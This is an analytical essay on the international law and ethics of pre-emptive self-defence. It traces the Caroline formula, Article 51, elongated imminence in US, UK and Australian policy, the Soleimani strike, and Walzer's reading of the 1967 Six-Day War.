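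It is also unclear whether Webster was describing existing law. In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen because it feared that Napoleon would attack from Denmark, and justified this as self-preservation. Ten years later American forces entered Spanish Florida and called it self-defence. Neither operation would likely have passed Webster's test. Two governments could hardly bind all the others by exchanging letters, and Ashburton had diplomatic reasons to agree because he wanted the ill feeling "buried in oblivion". As late as 1923, when Italy bombed and occupied Corfu after the assassination of an Italian, the ambassadors who handled the dispute upheld the occupation without considering proportionality.

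Scholars did more than governments to make the formula famous. In 1938 the English lawyer Robert Jennings credited the *Caroline* affair with turning self-defence from a political excuse into a legal doctrine, and later writers repeated the claim. Green found only scattered references by states, such as Israel's after it rescued hostages from Entebbe in 1976 and Iraq's during its war with Iran in 1980. He argues that the formula's origins matter less than what states have accepted since 1945. They have almost universally accepted necessity and proportionality, so he treats Webster's words as a useful guide to the law, not the law itself.

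### Is imminence only evidence of necessity?

Webster wrote of an instant necessity, not an imminent attack, and Thomas Oakley, then a US Army lawyer, argued in *Through the Looking Glass* in 2020 that the modern debate focuses on the wrong word. He was writing after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani and critics asked whether Soleimani had been planning an imminent attack. Oakley thinks the proper question is whether a state needs to use force now, and that an imminent attack is relevant evidence of that need but neither sufficient nor essential. A border skirmish may be about to break out without requiring a military response, and a grave threat may become unstoppable long before the enemy is ready to attack.

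He reduces Webster's formula to three conditions. Someone must have carried out or threatened an armed attack or equivalent measures. The alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable. The state must have sound intelligence that force is "presently required to protect national security interests".

These conditions would rule out some strikes. In 2018, shortly before becoming US national security adviser, John Bolton argued that the United States could lawfully attack North Korea first. Oakley replies that the high-level talks that followed showed there had still been a choice of means.

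Oakley went further in *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (April 2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, a law of war centre at West Point. He argues that a state building weapons of enormous destructive power, with the intent and capability to use them, has in effect committed itself to a course of action. If it will soon be too strong for anyone to attack without intolerable consequences, another state may have a "last chance" to act. Oakley accepts that this is preventive self-defence and says that it has "genuine legal weight".

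On this reading, even the raid on the bomber factory might be lawful. Suppose the neighbour intends to use the bombers and will finish installing air defences around the site next month. The other state would then have to strike within weeks or lose its chance, even though the first bomber would still be three years away.

Almost every rising power gives its neighbours a last chance of this sort at some point. The claim that sanctions and new allies will fail over the following years is a forecast made by the government that wants to strike. Oakley's version weakens Webster's "no moment for deliberation" to "presently required", and a government that has watched a factory go up for two years has had plenty of time to deliberate. The reference to "national security interests" loosens the test further. Lubell notes that in a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice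 held that states may not use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the limits of Article 51.

Oakley acknowledges the danger and cites Crimea as an example of how far a state may stretch a plea of necessity. He answers that a state willing to invent a necessity could just as well invent an imminent attack. That is true, but a false claim of imminent attack is easier to expose, because outsiders can look for fuelled bombers and written orders but can't check what a neighbour might have decided three years later. Oakley also wants governments to publish their evidence on each condition. This would help historians and perhaps deter the weakest claims, but the evidence would come out only after the strike.

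Other lawyers give timing more weight in the test. Green treats imminence as an element of necessity and proportionality. Lubell lists it as a separate requirement, because an imminent attack may still be stoppable without force. Oakley is right that imminence alone does not justify a strike, but that does not show that a state may strike without it.

### The Nuremberg tribunal on Norway

Germany invaded Norway, a neutral country, in April 1940. At Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the surviving German leaders after the war, the defence claimed that Germany had acted to forestall an Allied landing. The claim had some basis, since Britain and France had made their own plans for Norway.

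The tribunal took Webster's formula as its test. In the passage that Lubell quotes, it found that the Germans had planned the invasion, at most, to prevent an Allied occupation "at some future date", not to forestall "an imminent Allied landing". The invasion was therefore preventive at best, and the tribunal held that it was an act of aggression. It also rejected the argument that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to act, because international law could have no effect unless a court could examine such a claim afterwards.

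The German invasion of Norway resembles the *Caroline* affair more closely than most modern cases, because Germany entered a neutral country to keep an enemy from using it. This also makes the judgment less helpful to a state that wants to strike the enemy itself. The judges did not need to decide what Germany could have done if an enemy landing had really been imminent. They were also judging conduct from 1940, before the Charter existed, so their ruling could not settle what Article 51 means.

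### "If an armed attack occurs"

As early as 1947, Josef Kunz wrote that an imminent attack "does not suffice" for self-defence under Article 51. Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup also took this restrictive view, which starts from the plain meaning of the article's words "if an armed attack occurs". The drafters mentioned threats elsewhere in the Charter. Article 2(4) forbids the threat of force as well as its use, and Article 39 empowers the Security Council to deal with "any threat to the peace". The different wording suggests that a state may act alone against an attack but must take a threat to the Council.

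Restrictive readers also worry about the effects of a looser rule. Proving that an attack has happened is usually easier than proving that one was coming. And if two hostile states may each strike when they expect an attack, each has a reason to strike first. Deeks describes this as states pre-empting each other's pre-emptive acts.

The permissive view relies on the word "inherent". Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that Article 51 left intact the traditional right to act against an imminent danger. Supporters of this view point out that the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals both cited Webster's test. They add that the drafters can hardly have expected a government to let an enemy destroy its cities before defending them. The equally official French text of the Charter gives them a little more support because it refers to a state that is the object of "agression armée", or armed aggression, which may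 begin before an attack does.

The appeal to an inherent right depends on what that right contained in 1945. Before the *Caroline* affair, and for some time afterwards, states claimed a vague right of self-preservation, broad enough for Britain to invoke at Copenhagen. Permissive readers do not want to revive that right, so they need to show that states had adopted Webster's narrower rule by 1945. Green finds little sign of it in state practice between 1842 and 1945. The restrictive view has better support in the text, but a government that was certain of an imminent attack would probably not wait for it, whatever its lawyers advised.

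Some restrictive readers therefore leave room for an early response. Brownlie conceded that a state could sometimes use force against apparently offensive operations that had not yet resulted in an attack. Yoram Dinstein argues that an attack begins before the bombs fall, once the other side has "committed itself" to it "in an ostensibly irrevocable way". He calls the response interceptive self-defence. If the neighbour's two hundred bombers were already flying towards the border, Dinstein would presumably let the defender shoot them down. At midnight, however, they are still on the ground and the neighbour can cancel the order, so a raid on the airfields would be harder to justify on his view. A permissive reader would allow the raid if the evidence was good and nothing else could stop the take-off.

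### Where the Court, the UN and governments stand

The International Court of Justice has not resolved the dispute. In *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986, it observed that neither side had raised the lawfulness of responding to an imminent attack and said that it "expresses no view on that issue". It took the same position in the Congo case in 2005. Green notes that the 1986 judgment also doesn't mention Webster's formula, although an American reservation kept the Court from applying the Charter to the case and it had to rely on customary law. If the formula were the foundation of that law, the judges might have been expected to mention it when they confirmed the conditions of necessity and proportionality.

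The Court did discuss the meaning of "imminence" in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam project on the Danube. It equated the word with "immediacy" or "proximity", but added that a distant peril might count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Lubell warns against applying this to war. The Court was considering environmental damage, which scientists can estimate, whereas forecasting an attack requires predicting what another government will choose to do.

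The UN panel of 2004 was much less cautious than the Court. Its conditions for a state to act alone are close to Webster's, and it attributed them to "long established international law". The panel gave the example of a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. Such a threat might be real, but it was not imminent, so it was a matter for the Security Council. In 2005 the Secretary-General repeated the distinction and said that Article 51 fully covered imminent threats, as lawyers had "long recognized". Brownlie and Henkin had not recognised this, and neither report could change the Charter.

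Several governments have taken the same middle position. In April 2004 the British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, told the House of Lords that successive governments had claimed a right to use force against an imminent attack, but that international law did not permit a strike against a more remote threat. States that claim to be acting early generally call the danger imminent, as Pakistan did over Kashmir in 1948 and Jordan did when British troops arrived to protect it in 1958. In the Georgian war of 2008, Russia alleged that Georgia had been about to attack Abkhazia. Georgia answered that it had planned no imminent attack, so Russia had no right of self-defence.

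Other governments have rejected any right to strike first. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Britain and some other states that condemned the raid objected that Israel had faced no imminent threat. Many others held that even an imminent threat could not justify self-defence. Israel had met much less criticism for its opening strike in the Six-Day War of 1967, which many observers regarded as a response to an imminent attack. In 2002 the United States tried to broaden the right to strike first by adapting the concept of imminence to new weapons and enemies, but most governments did not accept the change.

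It can be difficult to tell which view a government holds. A government that condemns a strike because no attack was imminent may not accept that an imminent attack would have made the strike lawful. Iran, for example, said that no armed attack had preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq and that Iraq posed no imminent threat, an objection that fits either reading of Article 51.

Writers have differed on how widely self-defence against an imminent threat is accepted. In 2006 Green called it "controversial but arguably lawful". By 2015 Deeks found many states and scholars comfortable with it and considered the strict view a minority one. Lubell, writing in the same handbook as Deeks, found it hard to identify a majority among commentators at any given time, though he saw support growing. He also found that most writers, including critics, agreed that the law could allow a first strike only against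 an imminent attack.

By 2015, opinion leaned towards a right to use force against an imminent attack, though the question was still unsettled. There was far less support for striking at a distant threat.

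## How far have states stretched imminence since 2001?

The United States, Britain and Australia have each said publicly that closeness in time is only one factor in whether an attack is imminent. They also consider how likely the attack is, how serious it would be, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Such readings are known as elongated imminence. The three governments developed theirs mainly to justify strikes on terrorist groups, though some of the American wording also covers attacks by states. Few other governments have endorsed these readings.

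### Why terrorism put pressure on the word

Governments can usually see an army preparing to invade, because it has to move troops, fuel and ammunition, but a terrorist group preparing to bomb a train may give no sign until the bomb explodes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials argued that a test based on visible preparations would never let them act in time. In September 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, called for "a more flexible understanding of 'imminence'" for such groups. He also claimed, in the passage Deeks quotes, that a growing number of allies agreed. Brennan's position was more modest than that of the 2002 National Security Strategy, which had claimed a right to act first against hostile states as well.

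According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, the phrase "elongated imminence" came from Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser. Koh compared the United States to a woman whose husband has beaten her repeatedly and who doesn't have to wait for him to raise his hand again. The comparison helps explain why an enemy's record of past attacks matters so much in the later texts. Unlike most women who kill their husbands, however, a government that orders a drone strike usually doesn't have to justify itself in court.

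### The white paper

The fullest early version appears in the Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), a white paper dated 8 November, less than six weeks after an American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and al-Qaeda cleric, in Yemen. Some members of Congress received the paper in the summer of 2012, and it leaked to the press in February 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Memo gives U.S. broad powers to kill Al Qaeda targets* (2013) called Congress's response muted.

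Justice Department lawyers set three conditions for killing an American who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda. An informed, high-level official had to determine that he posed an imminent threat of violent attack, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the law of war. The lawyers said the first condition did not require "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place in the immediate future.

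The US Justice Department's white paper on targeted killing argued that certain al-Qaeda members were always plotting, and that the group would attack as regularly as it could. The government might not know about every plot, so it could never be confident that no attack was about to occur. It might therefore have only a limited "window of opportunity" in which a strike was likely to succeed without killing many civilians.

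On this reasoning, the chance that a government has missed a plot counts as a reason to strike, even though finding no plot would normally give it less reason to use force.

The white paper also applies "imminent" to a person, whereas Webster had asked about the need to act at a particular moment. If a leader had recently taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat, the lack of evidence that he had "renounced or abandoned such activities" would support the conclusion that he still posed one. He could therefore remain an imminent threat for years, even if no one learned of a new plot.

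The lawyers discussed imminence as part of the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, not as a general rule for starting wars, and said that they were not setting minimum requirements for a lawful strike. They also argued that the United States was already in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda. Noura Erakat, in *New Imminence in the Time of Obama* (2014), objects that the administration mixed two bodies of law. In an existing armed conflict, a fighter is a lawful target because he is a fighter, whether or not he is about to attack. Imminence matters only if the government relies on self-defence.

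### The last-window test

The white paper's "window of opportunity" resembles a test that the American lawyer Michael Schmitt set out in 2008. As Deeks describes Schmitt's test, a state may use force in the last window in which it can defend itself effectively against an enemy that has both the intent and capacity to attack.

Supporters of the last-window test accept that waiting leaves time for peaceful means and better evidence, but they think these benefits matter little if the state loses its only means of defence by waiting. Deeks gives the example of a country that stores nuclear weapons and is about to pass some to a terrorist group. Under the test, another state with concrete intelligence of the transfer could attack the store, because it might never find the weapons once the terrorists had them. Fear that the country might hand some over one day would not be enough to justify an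 attack.

The test can be stricter than one based only on time. If the police can arrest a group at an airport tomorrow, today is not the last chance to stop the bombing it plans for the weekend. But the last chance can also come years before an attack, as it might for a state whose neighbour is installing air defences around a factory that makes bomber aircraft. Supporters therefore also require considerable certainty that the attack is coming and only a short time until it begins. Without those two requirements, the test would permit many preventive strikes.

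Deeks expects technology to affect the imminence test in both directions. A cyber attack can reach its target in less than a second after little or no visible build-up, so the last chance to stop it may come well before anyone is sure it is coming. But drones and satellites that watch a weapons site for weeks can make waiting safer, because they give the defender a better idea of what the enemy is doing.

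### Bethlehem's five factors

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, who had recently been the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups. He had discussed the subject with government lawyers from several countries and offered the principles as a basis for wider debate. Under Principle 8, a government deciding whether an attack is imminent should weigh all the relevant circumstances, including:

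- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to "a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity"
- the likely scale of the attack, and the harm it would do if nobody acted
- the likelihood of other opportunities for effective action that would do less harm to bystanders

Bethlehem added that a state may consider an attack imminent without specific evidence of where it will happen or exactly what form it will take, provided it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for doing so. Lord Goldsmith had said much the same in his 2004 statement to the House of Lords, which the Department of Justice quoted in support of its white paper. Neither said this about the attack's timing, but Bethlehem listed timing as one of several factors, so the others can outweigh it.

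Suppose eight people living in a lawless border district have bombed two trains in the neighbouring state in the past year, killing thirty passengers. An informer reports that they have obtained explosives for a third bombing, but he does not know the date or the target. On Thursday night all eight will meet at an isolated farmhouse. They will then scatter to flats in crowded cities, and the informer will lose contact with them. The local government cannot get police or soldiers to the farmhouse in time, but the neighbouring state could send a drone.

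| Factor | What the state knows | Does it support a finding of imminence? |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy | A bomb in a public place, perhaps in days, perhaps in months | Only partly |
| Probability | Declared intent, two earlier bombings and a new supply of explosives | Yes |
| Pattern of armed activity | Two bombings in a year by the same people | Yes |
| Scale | Probably a dozen or more deaths, judging by the earlier bombings | Yes |
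| Other opportunities | None after Thursday that would not endanger people in neighbouring flats | Yes, strongly |

Under Principle 8, the state could reasonably call the third bombing imminent even though it might be months away. A lawyer who looked only at timing could not reasonably call it imminent, but she might argue that the bombings form one continuing attack that the state may act to end.

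Small changes in the facts would weaken the case for striking first. If the eight met at the farmhouse every month, Thursday would not be the last chance. If the informer could follow them to the border, the police might arrest them there. If the eight had bombed nobody and had no explosives, the state would have evidence of hostility but little evidence that an attack was coming.

Bethlehem does not, however, weight the factors or say how many a state needs. One official could stress the thirty deaths and another the missing date, and Principle 8 would not settle their disagreement. Even if the threat were imminent, the state would still have to show that the strike was necessary and proportionate, and explain why it could bomb the territory of a country that had not attacked it. The United States justifies such bombing by claiming that the other country is "unable or unwilling" to deal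 with the threat, a standard that is itself controversial.

### Three governments adopt the wider reading

Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, adopted Bethlehem's factors in a speech in April 2016. In December the Obama administration repeated them almost word for word in its *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks Guiding the United States’ Use of Military Force* (2016), and claimed that other countries increasingly accepted the need to adapt imminence to modern terrorism.

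The report broadened Bethlehem's principle, which he wrote for armed groups. The administration said it would apply the factors to a first use of force "against another State or on its territory", so a government could use them to assess the bomber factory. The three-year wait and the lack of earlier attacks would count against a strike, but the scale of a future bombing campaign and the risk of losing the chance to prevent it would count in favour.

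The report also limited when the factors applied. Once the United States had lawfully begun fighting a group, it did not have to reassess imminence before each strike while hostilities continued. Most of its drone strikes on al-Qaeda fell under this rule. In 2013 Obama had promised, as a matter of policy, to use lethal force outside war zones only against people who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, a phrase that makes sense only if "imminent" no longer means about to happen.

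In August 2015, a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not yet approved military action. The government justified the strike as self-defence, saying Khan had been planning attacks in Britain.

The Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, explained the government's wider legal view in London on 11 January 2017. The Law Society of Scotland's *International law evolving to respond to terror threats* (2017) quotes him as saying that the question was "not so much who threatens an armed attack" as how to judge whether one is imminent. He endorsed Bethlehem's factors for judging threats from armed groups. His office argued in a press release that terrorists could now quickly direct attacks that once took months to plan. Wright maintained that the basic principles of the law had not changed. Just Security's *A Must Read Speech* summarises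 him as saying that Britain would turn first to its criminal justice system.

Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* criticised Wright's speech for failing to distinguish two very different interpretations of "imminent" and for making the British government's position less clear than before. The word can mean that an attack is about to happen or that the chance to stop it is about to disappear. In the farmhouse example, only the second is known to be true.

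Australia's Attorney-General, George Brandis, was clearer on this point in a lecture at the University of Queensland on 11 April 2017. He said that a state may act when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state will otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively, which is very close to Schmitt's test. According to Just Security, Brandis intended the lecture to complement Wright's speech. He was concerned with cyber attacks as well as terrorist bombings, according to the ILA Reporter's *Attorney-General George Brandis outlines Australia’s position at international law* (2017).

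### The killing of Qassim Soleimani

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed General Qassim Soleimani near Baghdad airport. He commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that arms and directs allied militias abroad. The United States blamed one of these militias for a rocket attack that had killed an American contractor in Iraq a week earlier, and militia supporters had since attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. Soleimani was a senior officer of a state, so his killing extended the debate about imminence beyond the armed groups that Bethlehem and Wright had discussed.

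President Trump first said Soleimani had been plotting "imminent and sinister attacks" on Americans. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo soon conceded that "we don't know precisely when and we don't know precisely where". On 10 January Trump suggested the targets had included four embassies, but two days later Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he had seen no specific evidence of this. On 13 January Trump insisted the threat had been imminent, but added that it "doesn't really matter because of his horrible past".

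By then the administration had given the Security Council a different legal justification. In a letter of 8 January it described the strike as a response to an escalating series of armed attacks by Iran and the militias it supported. In February it told Congress that these earlier attacks were enough to justify self-defence, although there had also been a threat of more.

A state that has already suffered an armed attack does not have to prove that the next one is imminent. But it must show that force is necessary to stop further attacks, because modern law does not allow armed reprisals. When the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, the Trump administration said it aimed to deter Iran, which could mean either preventing further attacks or carrying out a reprisal. Agnès Callamard, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, concluded later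 that year that the United States had not shown an imminent threat to life and that the killing was unlawful.

Pompeo's admission that he did not know precisely when or where the attacks would happen would not have ruled out self-defence under Bethlehem's factors. There was a pattern of attacks, and the administration could have argued that it would rarely get a better chance to strike Soleimani away from crowds. It would also have needed to explain why killing him would stop the plots, which other officers could presumably have carried out.

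In 2025 the United States again said it was already in an armed conflict. That September it began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs from Latin America, and soon afterwards it told Congress that it was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels. If that were true, under the rule in the 2016 report it would not have to show that each boat posed an imminent threat. But the rule applies only if a state has first suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one, and many lawyers denied that drug smuggling was an armed attack.

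The last-window argument has also continued to spread. Oakley wrote in April 2026 that at least one state had recently alluded to it when justifying a military campaign, claiming that its adversary would soon be too strong to attack. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 raised the question of whether a weapons programme could justify such a claim.

### Objections and replies

Erakat argues that nobody outside the government can check a claim of elongated imminence. Other states cannot examine secret intelligence about one man's intentions. She notes that a killing might come up to two years after officials decided the target was an imminent threat. The Department of Justice added to the problem by arguing that American courts were not an appropriate forum for reviewing these decisions.

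Supporters of the wider reading usually reply that governments can publish their evidence. Deeks expects other states to demand this, and thinks it may do more to resolve the dispute than further argument about the law. Brandis spoke of a "culture of justification", borrowing a phrase from the South African scholar Etienne Mureinik. But as with Oakley's similar proposal, the evidence would normally come out too late to prevent a mistaken strike, and the government would choose what to release.

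Erakat wants the Security Council, or a new body under it, to review uses of force. Alternatively, she would keep the old law of self-defence unchanged and have states plead necessity when they attack terrorists abroad, so that an exceptional act does not widen the general rule. Council review would probably fail if a permanent member had carried out the strike, since that member has a veto. Having states plead necessity would at least keep a narrow meaning of "imminent" for wars between states.

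Another objection is that powerful states are writing the rule for themselves. Few countries can kill someone on another continent with a drone, and the countries where the missiles land had little say in the new wording. Critics of Bethlehem complained that he had consulted the lawyers of a few militarily active states and treated their opinions as evidence of what the law should be for everyone. Erakat argues that either every state may use the wider reading, which would leave force largely unregulated, or only some states may, which would abandon the principle that the law applies equally to all.

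Other governments have made similar arguments. Suzanne Raine, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence*, quotes Vladimir Putin's speech announcing the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, in which he said that Russia had not "been left with any other opportunity" to protect itself. His formal claim under Article 51 was that he was helping two breakaway regions defend themselves, and Russia had ignored the UN Charter before Bethlehem wrote on the subject, so the wider reading of imminence did not cause the war. Still, governments that describe their own strikes as a last chance will find it harder to object when a rival does the same.

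Human rights groups object that the new definitions are too broad. Dixon Osburn of Human Rights First, quoted by Courthouse News, said that international law requires a threat to be specific and in the near future, and that the white paper requires neither. Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation* made a similar objection to Wright's speech. Raine warns against arguing that a threat remains imminent as long as the enemy exists. She adds that a successful campaign undermines its own legal basis, because an enemy that has lost most of its weapons is no longer about to attack.

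This objection is strongest against the white paper, since a leader of al-Qaeda could hardly rebut its presumption except by publicly leaving the group. It is weaker against Bethlehem's factors, which would count against a strike on a group that had no weapons or that the police could arrest next week. But a government that gave enough weight to the scale of a possible attack could use them to justify striking almost any feared enemy with dangerous weapons, much as Vattel's ruler could.

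Schmitt, whom Deeks quotes, replies that states in danger would quickly ignore an outdated and restrictive law. That may be a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that states have changed it.

### Which states accept the wider reading?

Only the United States, Britain and Australia clearly endorsed either Bethlehem's factors or the last-window test in the statements of 2016 and 2017. Other states have claimed a right to strike early, but in less detail. Deeks mentions Japan, which said in 2003 that it would attack North Korea first if it had firm evidence of a planned missile attack, and Russia, which threatened in 2012 to use "pre-emptive force" against missile-defence sites in Poland. In February 2019 India bombed what it called a terrorist training camp in Pakistan and said that it had faced an imminent danger. Japan, Russia and India did not adopt the full list of factors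 in these statements, and Japan's position fits the traditional meaning of imminence fairly well.

The main opposition comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly African, Asian and Latin American states. It has repeatedly declared that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. Mexico and Brazil, which are not full members, have also argued for a narrow reading. But the movement's joint declarations don't always reflect each member's view. India, a member, described its 2019 raid as pre-emptive.

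Most of the roughly seventy states outside the movement have said nothing about Bethlehem's factors. Some accept a narrower right to act early. In a 2019 paper on cyber operations, France said it might respond to an attack that had not yet begun, but only if the attack was both imminent and certain.

A rough count therefore gives three clear endorsements, a collective objection from well over half the world's states, and silence from most of the rest. This is far too little support for a new rule of customary law, which needs a general practice that states follow because they believe the law allows or requires it. In 1969 the International Court of Justice said that the practice had to be extensive and virtually uniform, and include the states whose interests were specially affected. American lawyers can argue that this last requirement gives extra weight to states that fight terrorist groups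 abroad. But Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Iraq are also specially affected, since the strikes happen on their territory.

Supporters of a broader reading of imminence may treat other governments' silence as consent. In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, concluded that silence can count as acceptance only if a state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A speech in London or Queensland hardly requires every foreign ministry to reply. A strike more clearly calls for a reaction, but governments may stay silent because they dislike the target or need American aid.

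Deeks found in 2015 that the law might be moving towards allowing earlier uses of force, but that there was not enough evidence to be sure. The three governments' statements in 2016 and 2017 clarified their positions but did not establish general support for the wider reading. Later strikes are hard to interpret because states often give several justifications at once, such as an earlier attack, an existing war or the local government's consent. When other states do not object, it is hard to know which of these justifications they have accepted.

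## When does a threat justify striking first?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a state may sometimes strike first even when no attack on it is imminent. The enemy must clearly intend harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must make the danger much worse. Some later writers would also allow strikes on threats that are still years away. Others defend the requirement of imminence, arguing that a state that has not yet decided to attack has done nothing to lose its right not to be bombed.

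### Walzer's sufficient threat

Walzer places first strikes on a spectrum. At one end he puts Daniel Webster's formula from the *Caroline* affair, which he likens to a reflex because it lets a state act only at the last moment. At the other end are the wars that European rulers fought to stop a neighbour from growing too strong.

He finds Webster's rule too narrow because a government can be in serious danger while it still has time to think. It may have a week to decide and several options, but every option short of war may make the country easier to attack.

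His objection to preventive war is mainly about the people it kills. Soldiers massed for an attack are already instruments of aggression, but the soldiers of a state that is merely getting stronger may be guarding a frontier or training recruits, as every state's soldiers do. They "may or may not represent a distant danger", and an attacker can never be sure it had a right to kill them. He also cites Edmund Burke's complaint that wars for the balance of power had been fruitless.

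Walzer therefore draws the line at what he calls a sufficient threat. The enemy must show "a manifest intent to injure" and have prepared actively enough to make that intent a "positive danger". The situation must also be one in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, "greatly magnifies the risk". Vattel had accepted a record of ambition as evidence of hostility, but Walzer requires current, particular signs.

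For Walzer, boasts and insults are not enough to justify striking first, and neither is an ordinary arms race unless it breaks a limit that both sides have accepted. Even a violent incident may be a way of quarrelling without going to war. Alliances, mobilisations, troop movements and blockades count as sufficient threats in some circumstances but not in others. Walzer gives no list of threatening acts and sets no time limit.

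Suppose a neighbour has threatened war and is moving crews and bombs to airfields near the border for an attack that is probably a few weeks away. Under Walzer's test, the threatened state could raid the airfields if delay would put it in much greater danger. The test would not allow a state to bomb an aircraft factory in a country that has threatened nobody and is three years from completing its first aircraft, because there is still time to find allies or build air defences.

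### The three weeks before the Six-Day War

Walzer's main example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. In mid-May, Soviet officials spread reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. UN observers almost immediately said the reports were false, but on 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began a large build-up in the Sinai desert, next to Israel. Four days later it expelled the UN force stationed there. On 22 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, which lead to Israel's only port on the Red Sea, to Israeli ships.

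Late in May Nasser declared that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. On 30 May Jordan agreed to put its army under Egyptian command in the event of war. Syria had already made a similar arrangement, and Iraq joined the alliance on 4 June. Israel attacked the next morning and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

Walzer treats Israel's air raid as the start of the violence, not as the first battle of a war that began when the straits were closed on 22 May. Israel had warned for years that it would treat a closure as a cause for war, but its cabinet was still arguing about whether to fight. In his view, whoever starts the violence has to justify it, whatever happened before.

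Walzer cites Nasser's speeches and military moves as evidence of intent to injure, and says the moves "served no other, more limited goal". But a page earlier he writes that Nasser would almost certainly have been delighted to keep the straits closed and his army on the border without a war, which would have been a more limited goal. Nasser's threat to destroy Israel was also conditional on war breaking out. Still, a blockade is an injury in itself, and Nasser plainly intended it.

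The evidence of active preparation is stronger. Egypt had moved an army to the frontier, removed the observers who stood in the way and gathered allies on Israel's other borders.

Walzer's argument about waiting depends on how the two armies were organised. Egypt had a large force of long-serving regulars and could leave it in the Sinai indefinitely. Israel could match it only by calling up reservists, who could not stay in uniform for long. If Israel sent them home, it would be open to attack whenever Egypt chose. Its leaders first looked for a political settlement, but the Western powers were unwilling to pressure Egypt, and Israel grew more isolated each day. Walzer concludes that there was a limit to how long Israel had to keep trying, though he accepts that the need to attack was not "instant and overwhelming" in Webster's sense.

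He also describes the fear in Israel, where people emptied the food shops and workers dug thousands of graves in the military cemeteries. He doesn't think fear alone gives a right to strike, but he considers this fear "just" because the danger was real and Nasser had created it on purpose.

### Did Egypt intend to attack?

Walzer thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war. Israel later published captured plans for an invasion of its southern desert, but he reads them as plans for a counter-attack or for a first strike at a later time.

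Some of the Israelis who took part have said much the same. Yitzhak Rabin, who commanded the army in 1967, told *Le Monde* the following year that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet a few days before the attack, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations had not proved that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. But the historian Michael Oren describes an Egyptian plan, called Dawn, to strike Israel in late May, which Nasser cancelled at the last moment.

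If Rabin and Begin were right, the Israeli strike would fail a strict imminence requirement. It would still pass Walzer's test, which depends on whether the enemy has created a serious and growing danger, not on whether it has set a date to attack. Walzer says explicitly that a state can be guilty of aggression even if it has attacked nobody and probably has no immediate intention of doing so.

American intelligence is a bigger problem for Walzer's argument. In late May President Lyndon Johnson told Israel's foreign minister that his advisers expected Israel to win even if Egypt attacked first. If they were right, waiting would have meant more Israeli deaths and perhaps a ruined economy, but it might not have threatened the country's existence. Walzer's general formula allows a state to fight when holding back would "seriously risk" its territory or independence. He admits that a word like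 "seriously" leaves a great deal to judgment.

The Israeli cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and that night Israel's attack was the only one that was certainly imminent. If Egypt had learned of the vote, it could have claimed a right to strike first under Webster's formula. Walzer could answer that Egypt had created the crisis and couldn't plead self-defence against its result. But that answer depends on who was responsible for the danger, which a test based on timing doesn't cover.

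In January 2026, Walzer told Haaretz (2026) that a war is pre-emptive when a state knows beyond any doubt that an attack is imminent, and that this is what happened in 1967. This standard is much stricter than the one in his earlier book, and Israel would not have met it if the book's account of Egypt's intentions is right.

### Imminence as a proxy for necessity

Walzer relaxes the imminence requirement, but the philosopher and lawyer Fritz Allhoff argues in *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) for abolishing it. Like Thomas Oakley, he treats imminence only as evidence that force is necessary. If force is the only way to stop a threat, he sees no reason to make the victim wait.

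Allhoff starts from American criminal cases. In one, a Nebraska prisoner stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had threatened to assault him that night. In another, an Alaskan fisherman escaped a man who had come at him with a hammer and threatened to kill him, then found the man the next morning and shot him in the back. The Alaskan court held that "inevitable" harm is not the same as "imminent" harm.

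The judges rejected both pleas of self-defence because the danger was not imminent. Allhoff thinks they could have reached the same result without mentioning imminence. The prisoner could have gone to the guards that evening and the fisherman could have gone to the police, so neither needed to use force.

The hardest case for him is Judy Norman's in North Carolina. Her husband had beaten and burned her for years, forced her into prostitution and threatened to kill her. The police came, but she was too afraid of retaliation to file a complaint. One night, while he was asleep, she took their grandchild to a neighbour, came back with a pistol and shot him. The state's highest court ruled in 1989 that the jury did not have to consider self-defence, because a sleeping man posed no imminent threat and she'd had "ample time and opportunity" to find another way out.

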